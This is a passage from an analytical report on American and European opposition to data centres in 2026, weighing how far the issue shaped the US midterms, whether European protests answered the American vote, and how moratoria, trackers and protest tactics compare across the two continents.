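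Definitions probably explain the rest of the difference between the counts. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, includes a measure only when the question itself is about data centres. It classes each possible outcome as "restrict" or "allow", however the question was worded. The list that the Massachusetts researchers use is looser and includes a ban on certain battery storage systems in Emporia, Kansas. In all of the counts, opponents of data centres won on nearly every measure.

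They also won by wide margins. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes in total, 77% of them for restricting data centres in some way. The average was fewer than 5,700 votes per measure. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the 2018 and 2022 midterms. If turnout was similar this time, less than 0.3% of voters voted on these measures. They also weren't a random sample, because a data centre question is most likely to reach the ballot where a developer has a project and residents have organised against it.

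The measures are weaker evidence about Congress than their margins suggest. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek event that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the areas that passed restrictions. A Republican in Ohio could vote to ban data centres from the town and vote for a Republican senator on the same ballot. The separate question may even have made that easier, since it let people object to data centres without abandoning their party.

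A ballot measure could also affect the other races by bringing in people who would not otherwise have voted. But if supporters of both parties wanted the restriction, it is not clear which party would have gained from the extra turnout.

### Campaign money

According to Rzeczpospolita, Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Action Fund wrote on X that large technology companies had spent more than $700 million supporting candidates in the midterms. He blamed firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta for the Republican defeat. These statements support the claim that voters rejected data centres only if the money went mainly to one side and the spending was about data centres.

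Accounts differ on where the money went. Turki describes it as support for Republican campaigns, while Mills reports that groups affiliated with one large network, Leading the Future, supported candidates from both parties. The network announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, expected the companies to keep playing "both sides of the aisle" to avoid strict regulation.

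Both accounts could be right, because $100 million is only a seventh of Aroneanu's total and the rest may have gone mostly to Republicans. It is also unclear what he counted. If he included personal donations from technology billionaires, a lot of the money would have been for causes unrelated to data centres, such as taxes or immigration. Campaign committees have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so someone could check much of the figure. Until someone does, it is better to treat $700 million as one campaigner's estimate.

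The results were disappointing for donors to super PACs favouring AI. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes in TIME that these groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Their failure is hard to interpret because Republicans lost almost everywhere, so money spent on Republicans would have looked wasted whatever the donors wanted. Where a technology group backed a Democrat who won, the same landslide counts as a success for the industry.

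### Prices, the president and the usual midterm loss

In his post about the $700 million, Aroneanu also wrote that Americans had voted decisively for candidates who campaigned against technology executives. As a campaigner, he has a reason to favour that interpretation.

Some of the industry's other critics are more cautious. Pat Garofalo works on state and local policy at Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against corporate power. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) starts from the premise that "no one thing decides an election". He lists high prices for groceries, housing and health care, the war in Iran and its effect on fuel prices, and the tendency of the president's party to lose midterms, all of which pointed to a Democratic victory even without opposition to data centres. But he writes that few people predicted the scale of that victory.

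The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. The Democrats won 259 seats this year, 44 more than in 2024. They gained about 40 in 2018, during Trump's first term, when almost nobody was campaigning on data centres. This year's gain looks much like the one Trump's unpopularity produced then, although the comparison is rough because several states have redrawn their districts since 2024.

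In the Senate, by contrast, the Democrats lost two seats in 2018 and gained seven this time. Much of the difference arose because in 2018 they were defending far more of the contested seats than the Republicans were. Even so, winning Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa, which Garofalo lists among the gains, takes more than a normal midterm swing. Opposition to data centres is one possible explanation for the additional swing, along with the war and the cost of living.

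Opposition to Trump is probably the largest part of the explanation. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, a CNN analysis (Edwards-Levy, 2026), describes a broad coalition of voters who were united against him but split over which issues mattered most. This fits the exit polls, in which a majority called data centres a major factor but very few people put them first.

The libertarian magazine Reason supports building data centres, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the backlash. Its writer Christian Britschgi argues that voters punished Trump and his party for defending the industry, and notes that even 3% naming it as the top issue is a big change from 2024, when practically nobody would have. But he says it would be "silly" to attribute such lopsided results to one issue, because Trump and the Republicans were unpopular on almost everything. The Massachusetts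 researchers suggest that Republicans' links with an unpopular AI industry "may have contributed" to their poor results, although the headline on their article states this as fact.

Prices and data centres partly overlap as explanations. Britschgi writes that voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity bills, and a plurality in NBC's October poll named the cost of living as their top concern. Someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill could tell a pollster that the issue was prices, and the 1% and 3% figures would then miss part of the effect. But that voter might have been just as angry about the bill if gas prices had raised it.

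People also had wider worries. In focus groups, Buchanan heard participants call data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Mamo found that voters were angry about a world moving too fast and out of their control, more than about any one thing AI was doing. Before the election, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* had described data centres as a convenient proxy for larger debates, in a passage about income inequality and the political influence of billionaires. If so, some of these voters would have turned against the party in power over something else had there been no data centres.

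Judging by the polls, the seat totals and the 2018 result, the Democrats would very probably have won the House even if data centres had not been an issue. The Senate is less certain, because only four seats separated the Democrats from losing control. The governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia are even harder to judge. A good test for those races would compare the swing in counties with a disputed data centre to the swing in similar counties without one. If the two were about the same, the issue probably had little effect on the results. A clearly larger swing in the counties with disputed sites would be much better evidence of an effect than anything in the exit polls.

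## Were the European protests a response to the American vote?

The organisers called the European protests at least two weeks before Americans voted, so the call itself was not a response to the vote. The campaign behind the protests had started in Britain in February. But the American movement was large and successful well before November and could have influenced the protests, and news of the election could have persuaded more Europeans to turn up.

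### When did the organisers call the protests?

The earliest dated call to protest came from Amsterdam on 20 October, two weeks before the vote. *6 november, Amsterdam* (Krebbers, 2026), a notice on the Dutch activist site Doorbraak, announced that Geef Tegengas was organising a "mass action" against the Microsoft data centre on 6 November. The group's objections covered electricity, housing, the power of big technology companies, armies' use of data centres for weapons and surveillance, and the mining of "blood minerals" for the hardware. The notice did not mention the American election.

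Neither did the organisers of a support demonstration near the site. Their appeal, *Supportdemo Stop Nieuwe Datacenters* (Wat kan ik doen?), begins with soaring gas prices and new homes waiting because the grid is full. They wanted to stop data centres "together with people from Spain to Poland". The only Americans they named were Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, whom they accused of putting up ugly, power-hungry buildings.

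The website of Stop Dirty Data Centres, which was online by 26 October, doesn't mention the midterms either. Its form for registering events may be a few weeks older. The form's web address ends in a ten-digit number that looks like a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If it is one, it corresponds to the afternoon of 1 October, 33 days before the vote. The organisers must have settled on the dates before they made the form.

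No organiser seems to have explained publicly why the coalition chose 6 and 7 November. The midterms are one possible reason, but an organiser who wanted to use the election would probably have mentioned it in the call. Events in Europe that November could also explain the dates. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, was preparing to vote on weaker energy rules for data centres, and the European Commission was holding its European AI Innovation Month, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*, a podcast interview with three of the organisers. The Berlin rally is the only event with a known reason for its date, the open day in Mariendorf, which was purely local.

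### The campaign started in Britain

The coalition took its name, its coordinator and the two-day format from a British campaign. On Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated protests across Britain under the name Stop Dirty Data Centres. Owen Espley, who manages the charity's work with communities facing data centres, called them the "first national days of action" in Computer Weekly's *UK to see weekend protests against ‘dirty datacentres’*. The slogan may be slightly older, because a British campaign page for Stop Dirty Data Centres, online by the first day of those protests, has a photograph of people holding a banner with the slogan outside the Royal Courts of Justice in London.

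Most of the February events focused on a particular site. In Potters Bar, north of London, campaigners went to a consultation held by the operator, Equinix, and encouraged residents to ask questions, according to Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026). In North Ockenden, on London's eastern edge, people protested against a proposed 600-megawatt data centre, nearly eight times the size of Microsoft's Amsterdam project. They feared they would have only 30 days to respond to more than 2,700 pages of planning documents. Hundreds of people also marched between AI companies' offices in central London to demand citizens' assemblies on AI.

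Computer Weekly describes the protests at that point as a call for stronger environmental protection, and a moratorium was not yet the campaign's main demand. But Leigh Tugwood, who co-chairs a residents' association in Iver Heath, west of London, already wanted a moratorium on all future hyperscale data centres until there had been an informed debate and a public inquiry. That is very close to what the European coalition asked for in November.

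The campaign continued through the spring and summer. On 25 March activists held a "People's Summit" opposite a Brussels hotel where the data centre industry was meeting. Extinction Rebellion's invitation, *People's Summit on Dataclouds and Energy*, says that ticket prices kept ordinary people out of the industry conference. On 4 June protesters marched outside the South by Southwest festival in London against the proposed data centre at Brick Lane, where campaigners want social housing. Jahangir's article describes the march as part of a series organised by the Stop Dirty Data Centres campaign.

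Activists had already occupied the Amsterdam site in June, about five months before the midterms. Dozens of people got in and blocked work, according to Dagblad010's report on the November occupation, *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026).

The European demand had been published by the end of July in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026), which argued that Europe should stop building large data centres until the Commission had shown how much capacity was needed and who would benefit. Of its four writers, Michelle Thorne later helped to organise the Berlin protest, Aurora Gómez Delgado helped to coordinate the campaign in Spain, and Rosi Leonard worked on the Dublin march. The fourth, Fieke Jansen, co-leads a University of Amsterdam research group that is on the coalition's list of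 supporters.

The organisers' reasons hardly changed after the American vote. The July essay has three headings, on the cost of living, dependence on American technology and fossil fuels, and the sacrifice of democracy and climate goals. On 4 November, as the American results came in, Turki quoted Thorne making the same three points in the same order and almost the same words. The organisers could easily have added a new argument if the election had given them one.

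### European opposition before 2026

Some of the groups that joined the coalition had been working on the issue for years. Gómez belongs to Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your Cloud Dries My River"), a Spanish collective concerned mainly with water. She told Jahangir that its members had spent four years travelling to very small places in Spain, which would mean they started in about 2022. They talked to villagers about data centres, mining and large energy projects, and to people in the cities about AI, and eventually brought the two groups together to talk.

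Dutch campaigners won their biggest victory even earlier. In 2021 Meta planned a huge data centre in Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam. According to Rogers and colleagues, opponents put posters on the town hall and organised a petition, and days before the council's vote 20 Extinction Rebellion activists occupied its public hall with banners reading "We want Greta, not Meta". Their allies in The Hague noticed that the state owned part of the land, and both chambers of parliament passed or debated motions urging ministers to use that ownership as leverage.

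The council approved the project in December 2021. Within months, the government had stopped new hyperscale developments, and voters in Zeewolde had given a council majority to a party that opposed the data centre. The Netherlands had therefore held a local election over a data centre more than four years before the American vote. Rogers and colleagues, writing for an American movement in July 2026, used Zeewolde as an example to learn from, so some of the influence ran from Europe to America.

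Residents of Marseille had organised against data centres by October 2024, two years before the midterms, when Euronews interviewed two activists under pseudonyms for *Meet the European data centre activists taking on Big Tech* (2024). Thorne and colleagues write that the growth of data centres there has halted the electrification of the port, so ferries continue to pollute the city. Leonard told Jahangir that there had already been "waves of calls for a moratorium" in Ireland.

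The wider public was also worried before the American campaign reached its peak. In October 2025 the polling firm Savanta surveyed people in five European countries for a group of campaign organisations. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe* (2025) gives these results:

- 75% were concerned about the effect of data centres on water in the surrounding ecosystem, and 69% about their own supply.
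- 72% were concerned about the water supply of local industries.
- 72% backed policies that require new renewable energy for new data centres.
- 64% disagreed with allowing data centres that run on fossil fuels.

Global Action Plan, Tu Nube Seca Mi Río and Friends of the Earth Ireland were among the organisations involved in the poll, and all three later joined the November campaign. They had an interest in finding high levels of concern, and asking people whether they are concerned about their own water supply encourages them to say yes. People who are concerned about water would also not necessarily march through Dublin. Still, the poll suggests that the public was receptive to campaigners a year before the midterms.

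### What the Europeans were objecting to

The most important common cause was the European Commission's plan to build data centres faster. The Commission aims to at least triple the EU's capacity, to 27 gigawatts or more. Thorne and colleagues complain that it has not shown why Europe needs the extra capacity or how companies use the data centres they already have.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would put much of the plan into practice. It would limit permitting in designated zones to 12 months, and Turki explains that data centres in those zones would count as "strategic projects" under a separate EU regulation. Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher at the Berlin rally, feared that this label would make it even harder for communities to influence planning decisions.

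Campaigners also distrust how the Commission arrived at the proposal. Turki reports that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 367 recorded lobbying meetings on data centre policy before the proposal was published. That number helps explain why protesters so often complain about secrecy and corporate power, though it doesn't show who persuaded whom. In AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers*, a guide for European communities that was online by May, Gómez says some Spanish mayors learned of projects in their own towns only after regional officials had finalised the agreements.

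The timing made sense for a European campaign. A Commission proposal becomes law only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, so in November there was still time to change it. Espley told Jahangir that the days of action were the moment for local groups to enter European politics and make politicians listen.

Germany had its own dispute, over its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. The act limits how much power new data centres may use for cooling and other overheads, and requires them to reuse some of their waste heat. The government wanted to relax the act, and the Bundestag was due to vote in November. Over the summer the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch collected more than 160,000 signatures against the changes, according to Turki. Lawmakers from the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party accepted the petition, while the centre-right CDU/CSU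 declined it. More than 20,000 people had also emailed members of the parliament's energy committee by 4 November.

Those numbers suggest that the dozen protesters in Mariendorf are a poor measure of German opposition. Signing a petition takes far less effort than protesting in person, but 160,000 people had signed one against a specific law before anyone knew who would control Congress.

The coalition's organisers readily admit that national complaints differed. Thorne and colleagues give several examples. In Ireland, data centres' electricity demand grew by 412% from 2015 to 2024, while all other demand grew by 2.8%. In the Netherlands, 50 schools and daycare centres could not be built because a large data centre had priority on the grid. For France, they cite 63 planned data centres needing 28.6 gigawatts, more than three times the EU's entire present capacity. That figure probably reflects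 what developers could ask for at those sites, not what they will build. In Britain, which has around 70 gigawatts of generating capacity, the energy regulator Ofgem counted 140 proposed projects that would need about 50 gigawatts, but most of them will surely never open.

Leonard attributed the growth of the Irish movement entirely to domestic causes. She told Jahangir that in the past year and a half companies had proposed many new data centres across the island while electricity bills were rising, and that affected communities had become much better organised. She also mentioned an unpopular plan for a terminal in the west of Ireland to import American gas produced by fracking, which Ireland bans.

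Some European governments were moving in a different direction from the Commission. In a newsletter essay on Stop Dirty Data Centres, Claire Godfrey of the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, lists a Spanish decree that tightens oversight and Danish emergency measures that put data centres at the back of the queue for grid connections. Campaigners who wanted proof that pressure could work could find some in Europe.

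### Did the longer American campaign have an influence?

Europeans knew about the American movement before the election. On 27 August Katharina Dröge, who co-leads the Greens in the Bundestag, published *Souverän gegen Big Tech* (Dröge, 2026), a strategy for European data centres. She wrote that the United States showed how uncontrolled expansion could lead to serious social conflict, and that broad resistance was forming in countless American communities. She used this as a warning to German politicians, but the same facts would encourage an activist.

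Jahangir told the organisers that public momentum in Europe had been slow compared with the United States and asked whether it had been hard to mobilise people. Gómez answered by describing her four years in rural Spain. Leonard agreed and turned to Ireland, mentioning American states only to say that Ireland had long had a higher share of its electricity going to data centres. Neither organiser mentioned the result of the American vote in reply, although the interview took place on 5 November, two days after it.

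Thorne and colleagues' essay is similar. It discusses the United States at length, but as the home of the companies that dominate European cloud computing and as a supplier of gas, and it doesn't mention American protesters. *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, makes a related complaint about ownership. Digital Realty, for example, is an American company that operates 113 data centres in Europe and entered the market by buying a Dutch company. Resentment of American technology companies is a transatlantic link, but it would exist even if Americans hadn't protested.

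None of this rules out American influence. People often pick up an idea from abroad without crediting it, and organisers have good reason to present a campaign as home-grown. European campaigners went from asking for better safeguards in February to demanding a moratorium by July, while moratoria were spreading in the United States. But Irish groups had asked for one for years, and the Dutch had obtained one. The American campaign probably wasn't the source of the demand but made it look more realistic.

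### Did the result bring out more people?

A turnout effect would need figures from both sides of 3 November, and nobody seems to have published a matching pair. The available numbers are these:

| Measure | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting organisations | 12 for the British protests in February; no published total for Europe | More than 100 on 4 November; 103 on 5 November |
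| Planned European actions | No published total | 85 on 5 November; almost 100 on 6 November |
| People at Microsoft's Amsterdam site | Dozens in June | Hundreds on 6 November |
| Largest known crowd | Over 1,000 in Milan on 10 October | About 2,000 in Dublin on 7 November |

The coalition already had more than 100 groups on the evening after the vote. Organisations with boards and members rarely join a campaign overnight, so nearly all of them must have signed up before the outcome was known. Counting the names on an archived copy of the supporters' list from October could test this.

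The number of planned actions may have risen slightly in the final days. Espley gave 85 "and counting" on 5 November, and The Irish Times reported almost 100 the next day. The difference could be a dozen late registrations or just rounding. Even if the number did rise, local groups often register events at the last minute.

Amsterdam is the closest comparison, because activists targeted the same building site twice. The crowd was clearly larger in November. But this time Geef Tegengas had advertised a mass action for at least 17 days, other groups had organised a supporting demonstration with a teach-in by university lecturers, and the occupation was part of a Europe-wide event. Any of these would explain a bigger crowd without the midterms. However, the mayor had banned the action, which may have kept some people away.

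The protest in Helsinki also has a rival explanation. Godfrey mentions the Finnish investigation into Google's compliance with environmental rules, which became news on 29 October, five days before the American vote. The investigation probably gave people in Helsinki a stronger reason to protest than the American vote did.

The American vote may have had a modest effect on the protests, but they would almost certainly have gone ahead at close to the same size if the Republicans had kept Congress.

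### Did the vote attract attention?

This is the most plausible effect, and some campaigners contributed to it. Godfrey delayed her newsletter by a day to coincide with the protests and wrote that they came "on the heels of" midterms in which data centres had been a ballot-box issue. She added that "there is now a crack in the political consensus". Her group was taking part in the days of action by urging councillors to reject a £900 million development in Oxfordshire, so she was writing as a participant who saw the American vote as good news for the cause.

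Godfrey's essay is the clearest sign that the result mattered to anyone on the European side, but she says only that the protests followed the election, not that the election prompted them. Most of her argument concerns European planning rules and the companies that profit from them. Campaigners had already organised their protest, and the midterms gave them a topical way to introduce it when editors were looking for stories about data centres.

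## Which tactics and messages do the two movements share?

American and European campaigners have the same main demand, a moratorium, and use most of the same everyday tactics. Several of these tactics appeared in Europe before the American campaign grew large. Campaigners have so far used ballot measures mainly in the US and, it seems, occupations mainly in Europe.

### How an American moratorium works

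Local authorities in the United States issue most of the permits that a data centre needs, so a moratorium usually starts with a city or county council. Seattle's council voted unanimously on 9 June to stop new applications for a year. The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* bars officials from accepting, processing or approving applications to open or expand a data centre or convert another building into one. The council declared an emergency, which needed a three-quarters vote, so that the pause could begin immediately. It also committed the city to studying the effects of data centres before writing permanent rules, according to GeekWire. More than 50 people testified before the vote. None spoke in favour of data centres, and many wanted a permanent ban.

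Seattle's pause covers data centres with an electrical capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, or about 20 megawatts. *Seattle's data center moratorium* (The Seattle Times, 2026), an article opposing the decision, compares that to the load of 16,000 homes. The pause does not apply to projects that entered the permitting process before it took effect. *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026) reports that two large projects did so just beforehand. Any council that debates a moratorium in public risks a rush of early applications, because developers can follow the debate and apply before the rules change.

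Most American moratoria have an end date, partly for legal reasons. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But the Court suggested that pauses of more than a year might deserve special scepticism, which may help explain why one year is a common length.

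Some places act before anyone has proposed a data centre there. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gives these examples from the summer:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while officials write land-use and environmental rules.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town in Minnesota.
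- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, stopped data centres until 2031 because its water supply is limited.

By August more than 530 American counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

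A state can also impose a pause by withholding its own permits. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would stop the state's environmental department from issuing permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Projects already under construction could continue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

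Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill. In May she had said she was not talking about a "flat-out moratorium", and the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* quotes her saying land use is the business of local governments. On 14 July she imposed her own moratorium by executive order, with a higher threshold of 50 megawatts. The state can't issue environmental permits for projects above that size until it has reviewed the general effects of large data centres, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder (2026). The bill would therefore stop a 30-megawatt project that the order allows.

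Another law firm, Hodgson Russ, expected Hochul to veto the bill by the end of the year. The bill had not yet reached her on 2 December, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that many environmental campaigners and residents of upstate New York wanted her to sign it. So the country's first statewide moratorium is an order that is weaker than the bill legislators passed.

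Still, campaigners had seen Governor Hochul of New York go from resisting a data centre pause to supporting one within two months. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she made the pause a centrepiece of her re-election campaign. Europeans who wanted an encouraging American example had one almost four months before the midterms.

Other Democratic governors have been more reluctant. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*. Democrats were still divided over moratoriums after winning the midterms. A month after the election, Washington State Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation while environmental justice groups asked for a moratorium, according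 to Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026).

### How a European moratorium would have to work

The local, national and European moratoria that Stop Dirty Data Centres wants would each need a different legal tool.

Some European towns already have something close to the American version. A German council that decides to draw up a new development plan can freeze building in the area for two years, with extensions, through a *Veränderungssperre*. The freeze must cover a defined area and depends on real planning work, so a council couldn't use it as a blanket ban on data centres.

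National governments can also take decisions away from towns. *Power and Place* (2026), a guide for developers by six law firms, published by the European Best Friends network, describes how several are doing this. The UK opened its approval route for nationally significant infrastructure to data centres in January. France, Spain and Portugal have special categories for strategic projects, and Italy has one for projects of €1 billion or more. Ireland had earlier passed legislation under which large applications bypassed local councils, according to Rogers and colleagues. In any of these countries, a large data centre could be built even if the local council had voted for a moratorium as strict as Seattle's.

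National moratoria are the most practical of the three. A government can change planning law, instruct regulators or decline to sell public land, and it answers to voters who can see the results. However, developers can build in a neighbouring country instead.

An EU-wide moratorium would be much harder to adopt. The EU has common rules on grid access, energy efficiency and environmental assessment, but it doesn't decide what a town may build. Its treaties generally require all member governments to agree before it adopts environmental measures that affect land use or town planning, so one government that wanted data centres could block a moratorium. The European Commission would also have to propose the law, and its current proposal would speed up construction.

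National rules vary a lot, even where the EU provides the framework. According to the law firms' guide, a data centre's backup generators usually trigger the environmental assessment. The threshold is 50 megawatts of backup capacity in Italy, 200 in Germany and 300 in the Netherlands, so campaigners in Milan can demand an assessment of a project that would not need one in Amsterdam.

A more realistic goal would be to remove the fast-track zones from the Cloud and AI Development Act, or to let countries opt out of them. Neither change would impose a pause, but either would leave governments and councils free to impose one. British groups would gain nothing from either, because the UK is outside the EU.

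### Who paused data centres first?

Singapore and the Netherlands both had early pauses on new data centres, starting in 2019. That July, Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped issuing permits while they wrote new rules. In 2026, Seattle adopted a pause much like Amsterdam's.

The Irish pause began for a different reason. In 2021 the national grid operator, fearing blackouts, stopped issuing new connections around Dublin. Campaigners had united behind a moratorium bill in parliament, but Rogers and colleagues point out that nobody had voted for the grid operator's pause. When it lapsed in December 2025, campaigners had no political victory to defend. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth are now suing to overturn the rules that replaced it.

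The pause didn't stop the industry from growing either. Data centres used 14% of Ireland's electricity in 2021 and 23% in 2025, because centres that already had grid connections could keep adding servers. This seriously limits what a moratorium can do about bills or emissions in the short run.

Campaigners in the Netherlands got a national rule after the fight over Meta's proposed data centre in Zeewolde. The Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and Meta gave up the project in July 2022. The government then restricted hyperscale data centres above 70 megawatts to two designated sites. That threshold explains the dispute over Microsoft's Amsterdam campus, which exceeds the limit at 78 megawatts if counted as one project but averages 26 megawatts per building if counted as three. Any rule with a size threshold, including New York's, will give developers a reason to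 split projects up.

The American measures came later. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of this year, and 14 states had proposals for a statewide moratorium. Seattle followed in June and New York in July.

American councils have used temporary building freezes for decades, including against fracking and cannabis shops, and would have thought of one for data centres without the Dutch example. But the Dutch freeze came first, so it is hard to describe the European demand as an American import. Americans added many recent examples, some of them in places with no history of environmental protest.

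### What Data Center Watch counts

To show that protest works, campaigners often cite the value of the projects opponents have stopped. Nearly all of these figures come from Data Center Watch.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Not given here | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

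The 2025 total comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026), and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The three periods add up to $354 billion, which fits Turki's figure of over $300 billion. Without the second quarter, the sum is only $286 billion. The total may count some projects twice, if opponents delayed them in one period and blocked them in another.

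Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counts a project as blocked when local authorities refuse it or when the developer withdraws in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed when opposition, a longer review or a lawsuit disrupts its timetable but the developer is still trying to build. Some headlines omit this distinction, such as Uko's (2026) *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, which describes the whole second-quarter figure as blocked.

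In the first report, which covers research from May 2024 to March 2025, only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. One Arizona project by the developer Tract made up $14 billion of that. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and in August announced a similar one nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked. If it is left out, the projects that opponents had fully stopped were worth about $4 billion, or 6% of the headline figure.

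The delayed projects include some that had since won approval. Powhatan County in Virginia, for example, approved a $3 billion data centre by 3–2 in October 2024, but the project remained on the list because it still needed a substation and power lines. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming opposition alone would oversimplify, since developers also have problems with power supplies, infrastructure and the market.

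According to Exponent (2025), Data Center Watch's parent company, 10a Labs, does research for AI and technology firms and compiles the data using language models and human analysts. It also sells the detailed reports. Data Center Watch has no obvious reason to flatter protesters. Its parent's customers want to know where they might lose money, which gives Data Center Watch a reason to be accurate about individual projects, but also to include a wide range of them.

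Another tracker, Relae, counts only projects that were stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community pushback ended 16 American projects worth $64 billion between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. That is far more in three months than Data Center Watch's first report found in its whole research period. The growth appears to be real, although the two trackers use different methods.

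The number of opposition groups has also risen quickly. Data Center Watch counted 142 in its first report, and Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 a few months later. Part of the increase from 142 to 396 probably reflects a wider search, since the first search covered only 28 states.

No comparable tracker seems to exist for Europe. Because nobody has counted the European projects that developers quietly abandoned, it is easy to overestimate how much more successful the Americans have been.

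### Other tactics

The earliest known examples of several tactics are European:

| Tactic | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a project to court | Athenry, Ireland; Apple gave up in 2018 | Prince William County, Virginia; a judge dismissed one case in 2024 |
| Voting out local supporters of a project | Zeewolde, 2022 | Cascade Locks, Oregon, 2023 |
| National days of action | Britain, February 2026 | July 2026 |
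| Occupation | Zeewolde council building, 2021; Amsterdam building site, 2026 | None known |
| Local ballot measures | None known | 41 places in November 2026 |

These dates depend on what journalists and campaigners recorded, so an older American lawsuit or a forgotten Swiss referendum could easily change the order. But they are good enough to show that Europeans didn't need to learn the basics from the American campaign.

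Objecting at a planning meeting is probably the most common tactic, and it is much older than data centres. Data Center Watch found that small American groups relied mostly on letter-writing campaigns and public comments. In January Fortune (2026) quoted Andy Cvengros, who helps run the data centre business of the property firm JLL. He counted seven or eight recent deals in which opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put signs in people's gardens, and called it "a huge problem". The protesters in Potters Bar did much the same when they coached residents before a consultation.

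Petitions have different targets on the two continents. The first Data Center Watch report found more than 23 American petitions with a total of about 31,000 signatures, an average of about 1,350 each, most likely from people living near a proposed site. AlgorithmWatch's petition in Germany had five times as many signatures as all of these together, but it concerned a national law. American petitions have multiplied since, and Seattle's council received 96,000 emails, so a city campaign can reach a similar scale.

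A lawsuit can help opponents even if it fails. In Virginia, activist groups filed at least three lawsuits against the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, but the groups appealed, and the project was still on hold in March 2025. In Paris, local groups argued that the American operator CyrusOne had split its data centre into stages to avoid a full environmental assessment. The court sided with the company, according to SOMO, and the campaigners plan to continue.

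American campaigners have used elections more than European ones. In Cascade Locks, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every councillor who had supported an Amazon project. Campaigners took the same approach nationally in 2026 by backing congressional candidates, but its success is harder to show at that level. Rogers and colleagues report that data centres also came up in French municipal campaigns.

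Ballot measures have spread less because many European countries give residents no right to force a binding local vote. Dutch or Irish campaigners, for example, would have no obvious way to repeat the results in Ohio. The nearest substitute is to elect a council more sympathetic to their cause, as voters in Zeewolde did.

Occupations may be more common in Europe because people there resist at a later stage. Most of the American campaign takes place before a council has voted, when lobbying can still influence the decision. Microsoft's campus in Amsterdam was already under construction, so the usual chances to object had passed. The Netherlands also has climate groups with years of practice in blocking roads and entering company sites. Data Center Watch's survey of American tactics mentions no occupations, although it ends in March 2025. The most theatrical American protest that Rogers and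 colleagues describe is a parade of farmers' tractors to a city hall in central Oregon, a tactic that is also common in Brussels.

### What the campaigners say

Stop Dirty Data Centres lists nine groups of reasons for opposing data centres. *The People Have Spoken*, published by the American group Food & Water Action in May 2026, is much blunter. It calls data centres "a leech on neighbors" and says they raise electricity bills, take drinking water and make noise.

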